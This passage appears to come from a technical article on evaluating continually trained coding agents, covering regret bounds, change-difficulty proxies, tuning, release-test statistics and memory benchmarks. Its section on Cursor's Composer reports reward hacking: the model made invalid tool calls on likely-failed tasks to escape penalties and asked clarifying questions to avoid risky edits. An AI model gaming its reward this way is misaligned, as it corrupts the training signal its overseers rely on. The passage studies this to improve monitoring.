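*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses separate budgets for changes in rewards and changes in transition probabilities. If the reward for a long patch falls from 1 to 0.6, this adds 0.4 to the reward budget, whether it falls all at once or in 40 steps of 0.01. If the operator later restores the old reward, the total is 0.8, although the net change is zero.

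*Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower limit on regret for linear bandits, which are simple problems where each action's average reward is a linear function of known features. With a variation budget B over T steps, no learner can guarantee a regret below the order of B^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so eight times as much change doubles the limit. If the environment keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to T, and so does the limit. The average regret per step therefore never shrinks to zero, however long the agent trains, and some loss after a change is not in itself evidence of a bad training method.

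#### Why low regret can require an unstable policy

Suppose the operator prefers short patches one week and long ones the next, without telling the agent. The agent earns 1 for a preferred patch and 0 otherwise. If it always writes short patches, its policy is perfectly stable, but it loses half of the possible reward. Switching soon after each change keeps its regret low but moves its policy by a total variation distance of almost 1 every week.

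Some algorithms with near-optimal regret discard what they have learned at regular intervals. The algorithm in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) divides training into epochs and restarts at the beginning of each. The ideal number of epochs is proportional to Δ^(2/3) × T^(1/3), where Δ is the variation budget, so eight times as much change requires four times as many restarts. This algorithm would do badly on any test of retention because it is designed to forget.

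The conflict between low regret and stability largely disappears if the agent can observe which conditions apply, because one fixed policy can write short patches in some weeks and long ones in others. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt to recent experience in their input while their weights stay fixed. It recommends reporting how quickly such an agent recovers after each change and how easily outdated experience misleads it, alongside dynamic regret. The agent can't simply delete old experience, because that experience becomes useful again if the earlier conditions return.

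Dynamic regret is hard to use outside simulations, mainly because nobody knows the best policy. An operator can substitute the best available checkpoint in each period, but this understates the regret if a better policy exists.

### Estimating how hard a change is

Training an agent for every possible change would be expensive, so Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *CHIRPs*, try to estimate the damage from the change itself. (The name stands for "change-induced regret proxy".) They first define the quantity they want to predict, with every return measured in the new environment:

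scaled regret = (best return − return of the old environment's best policy)/(best return − worst return)

If the best possible success rate in the new environment is 0.80, the worst is zero and the old policy scores 0.55, the scaled regret is (0.80 − 0.55)/(0.80 − 0), or about 0.31. This assumes that the agent's old policy was the best one for the old environment.

To compute the proxy, the researchers take the same action from the same state in both environments, record the next state and reward, and repeat this for a sample of states and actions. They then calculate the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of outcomes. This doesn't require training a policy, and with simulated robot arms, a sample of 50 states took about ten seconds for each pair of environments.

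In a simple grid world with 10,500 variations, the proxy had a correlation of 0.875 with scaled regret. For a harder test, the researchers trained 200 agents on ten robot-arm tasks and then added growing errors to their sensors and motors. The correlation fell to 0.60, partly because the agents tended to either succeed or fail completely. At that level, a linear fit on the proxy would explain only about 36% of the variation in scaled regret.

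The proxy also has some built-in limits:

- It gives the same distance in both directions, but the losses can differ. A driving agent trained on dry roads may crash on ice, while one trained on ice may cope with dry roads.
- Complete failure occurred at much lower values with the robot arms than in the grid, so the proxy needs calibrating for each environment.
- Scaled regret is undefined if the old policy can't run in the new environment, for example because the operator has removed a tool it used.

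The proxy did help in deciding when to reuse a policy. Birkbeck and colleagues grouped the ten robot-arm tasks by their distances and trained one policy for each group. When the task had a 10% chance of changing after each episode, the grouped policies succeeded in 79.7% of attempts, compared with 64.9% for a single policy trained on all the tasks. A large distance is a good reason to run the full comparison of policies and environments, but a small one is only weak evidence that a policy will still work, since a single changed command can make a repair fail.

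### Tuning without knowledge of the future

An operator might choose a learning rate by simulating a year of changes, then report how well the agent did in that same year. This overstates how well the method would work in use, because nobody can tune an agent on changes that haven't happened yet.

*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) proposes tuning an agent's settings only on the first k percent of its life. If an agent will run for 10 million steps and k is 1, the researcher tries each combination of settings for 100,000 steps, then uses the best one unchanged for all 10 million.

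They tested DQN this way in two small environments. In one, the agent catches falling objects, and two of the numbers it observes swap places every 10,000 steps. In the other, it balances a pole and the environment stays the same. In both, the agent did well at first and then collapsed. Short tuning periods favour settings that learn fast, regardless of how they perform later. In the catching game, one-percent tuning gave a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on the whole lifetime gave 0.0001.

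More tuning data didn't always solve the problem. In a grid world called Jelly Bean World, some rewards swapped every 150,000 steps. Tuning DQN's settings on the first 20% of the agent's lifetime covered both sets of rewards, but the tuned agent still did worse over its whole lifetime than one with standard settings.

Methods designed to preserve plasticity often helped, but none worked everywhere. Keeping weights near their initial values worked best in Jelly Bean World but made a simulated walking robot do worse. A 2025 version of the paper, *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally when tuned on the whole lifetime, but recent continual-learning algorithms did better than standard ones when tuning was limited. Lifetime tuning can therefore hide differences that a test of continual learning should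 reveal.

K-percent evaluation is stricter than most real situations, where an operator can retune an agent that starts to fail. Still, it makes sense to apply the same idea when comparing training methods on a year of past data, by tuning on the first month and keeping the settings fixed for the other eleven.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor trains Composer on the reactions of real users. Each five-hour cycle has four steps:

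1. Collect billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint.
2. Turn the users' reactions into rewards and update the weights.
3. Run the new checkpoint on a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench.
4. Release it if the tests show no significant regression.

The short cycle keeps training almost on-policy, but it leaves little time between deployments. Gazi and colleagues recommend that people use this time to study the collected data before revising the algorithm.

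Cursor also ran A/B tests, in which different users get different versions over the same period. With Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. A change in users' work can't explain these differences, since it would affect both versions. But Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error, and an A/B test compares the policies only under current conditions, so it doesn't measure skills that users don't currently need.

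#### Two ways to exploit the reward

The training also produced two unwanted behaviours that earned better rewards. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success earned 1 and failure −1, a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average, but an invalid call would keep the attempt out of the training data. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

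The other was the habit, described earlier, of asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. Cursor's engineers noticed it because they were monitoring how often the agent edited code. They could not have found either problem from the reward alone, since both behaviours helped the agent avoid penalties.

Simple counts of behaviour are therefore a useful addition to success rates. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives two more examples from training. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it used only the terminal. The engineers added rewards to correct such habits.

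#### A benchmark that changes too

CursorBench uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the company regularly replaces them as the work changes. The median task in the third version involves more than twice as much code as in the first. This keeps the benchmark realistic, but scores from different versions aren't comparable. If a checkpoint scores 60% on one version and its successor 55% on the next, the tasks may just be harder. Running the old checkpoint on the new version would show whether they are. Detecting forgetting also requires a fixed set of older tasks, even if they no longer represent typical work.

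### How many trials a release test needs

A checkpoint can fall from 80% to 78% and still pass most tests, because chance alone often causes differences of that size. To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂ in independent trials, the number needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the same kind of calculation. Starting from 80%, the formula gives:

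| New success rate | Trials per version |
|---|---|
| 70% | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 |
| 78% | 6,500 |
| 79% | 25,600 |

With 500 trials per version, the test would detect a fall from 80% to 78% only about 12% of the time. "No significant regression" can therefore mean that the test was too small.

Giving both versions the same tasks reduces the number of tasks required. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends this paired comparison in general, because variation in task difficulty largely cancels out. Suppose the old version alone succeeds on 5% of tasks and the new version alone succeeds on 3%. The difference is still two points, but the versions disagree on only 8% of tasks. The variance of the difference is then 0.08 − 0.02² = 0.0796 per task, compared with 0.3316 for independent trials. About 1,600 shared tasks are enough, although each version has to attempt all of them.

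Repeating the same few tasks is a less reliable way to add trials. Sixty-five attempts at each of 100 bugs make 6,500 trials, but they mainly show how the agent does on those 100 bugs. *evalci* accounts for this by grouping repeated attempts when it calculates the margin of error.

Repeated runs help measure the agent's own randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a two-point improvement takes nine complete benchmark runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95% power. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) gives a rule for the number of runs per agent: 16 × (standard deviation between runs)²/(difference to detect)². With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a two-point difference takes 16 × 2.25/4 = 9 runs, which matches the first paper's figure for 80% power.

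### Repeated tests and gradual decline

A release every five hours is about 34 a week. If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate and none of the releases is worse, the operator can expect 34 × 0.05 = 1.7 false alarms a week. The chance of at least one is 83%.

Dividing the 5% by 34 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%, but detecting a fall from 80% to 78% then takes about 13,400 trials per version. Another option is to repeat each failed test with new tasks and block the release only if the test fails again. This cuts false alarms to fewer than one every ten weeks, but it also lowers the chance of catching a real fall from 80% to 64%.

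Missed losses are more worrying because they can add up. If the operator allows each release to be 0.5 points worse than the one before, twenty releases can lose 10 points in total. At Cursor's pace, that would take about four days. The operator can prevent this by comparing each release with a fixed reference policy and limiting the total loss.

*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies this problem in software that diagnoses disease. It borrows the term "bio-creep" from drug trials, where the standard of treatment can decline over a series of new drugs even though each is almost as good as the last. In one simulation, each update made the software 2.5 points worse on one of two measures of accuracy and 1.25 points better on the other. The updates alternated between the measures, so every two updates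 lowered both by 1.25 points. A rule that compared each update only with the last approved version consistently let both measures decline.

Comparing updates only with the original version isn't enough either. If an agent has improved from 80% to 90%, a rule that allows a loss of five points from the original would accept a fall to 75%. In a simulation where the models first improved and then alternately got worse and better, this rule performed worst of the rules compared.

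Feng and colleagues compare each update with every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and reject it at the first failure. A bad update has to pass every comparison, so adding more doesn't increase its chance of approval, but it can cause more good updates to be rejected. In the simulation with alternating improvement and decline, comparing with only the last approved version gave the best average performance because it approved improvements sooner.

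These guarantees assume that conditions are fairly constant. Feng and colleagues point out that if the ranking of versions changes often, it is hard to define a wrong approval, since an update that looks bad today may be the best one next month. In a changing environment, the operator should at least rerun the reference policies under current conditions instead of using their old scores. After the library update, the old policy's score of 0.55 is too easy a standard for the new environment, but its 0.80 in the saved old environment is still a useful standard for retention.

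Test tasks also become less useful with reuse, because each time engineers adjust the training in response to test results, they fit the agent a little more closely to those tasks. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (2019) describes a system that tracks how often a test set has been used and warns the engineers when they need a new one.

### Agents that learn through memory

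Operators also have to test changes in an agent's memory, such as the notes it stores from past tasks. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that memory moves the stability–plasticity dilemma rather than removing it. Saving everything helps the agent learn quickly but fills the memory with duplicates and contradictions, which can make the right note harder to find. The survey recommends comparing the agent with a copy whose memory is frozen. If the weights have also changed, the operator can test each checkpoint with both the old and the new memory, as with the two environments.

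*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests the stability and plasticity of such agents separately. To test plasticity, it arranges tasks so that solutions or evidence from earlier ones are useful in later ones. It also includes ordinary sequences without this guarantee, and separate held-out tasks. Differences between types of memory were much clearer on the designed sequences. On the ordinary sequences and held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse. A benchmark with only one kind of sequence could miss either the benefit or the harm of memory.

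*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) scores both stability and plasticity. It divides tasks into variants and measures how much an agent gains from experience. Gain on the first task of each new variant counts as stability, and gain on later tasks within the variant counts as plasticity. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent that kept a notepad was the most stable but adapted less well to new information. Claude Code and agents that kept past tasks in their input were the most plastic. The stability score measures how well an agent uses old knowledge in a new variant, so a high score doesn't show that the agent can still do the old variants.

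### A minimal test protocol

For the software agent, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. Before each round, save the current checkpoint, its memory and a working copy of the environment. Write down which skills and habits must survive, and the largest total loss allowed for each.
2. Choose training settings on early data only, then leave them fixed while comparing methods on later data.
3. After the round, run the old and new policies in both the old and new environments, on the same tasks. Include skills that the round was not meant to change.
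4. Test every release for large losses. At 34 releases a week, about 600 trials per version will detect a fall from 80% to 70% with 80% power, while keeping the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%.
5. Once a week, compare the latest release with the original policy and the best earlier release on about 1,600 shared tasks. Approve it only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a loss of more than two points against either. If the versions disagree on 8% of tasks, an equally good release will pass each comparison about 80% of the time.
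6. Give the new version to a random share of users alongside the old one. Count broken tool calls, clarifying questions, edits and unconfirmed deletions as well as successes.
7. Replace some test tasks regularly, but keep a fixed set for retention. Keep the old checkpoint available in case the old conditions return.

The weekly test is too small to detect a one-point loss reliably, and random tasks can miss rare failures. The operator therefore has to create rare but serious situations, such as one in which a command would delete a customer's database.
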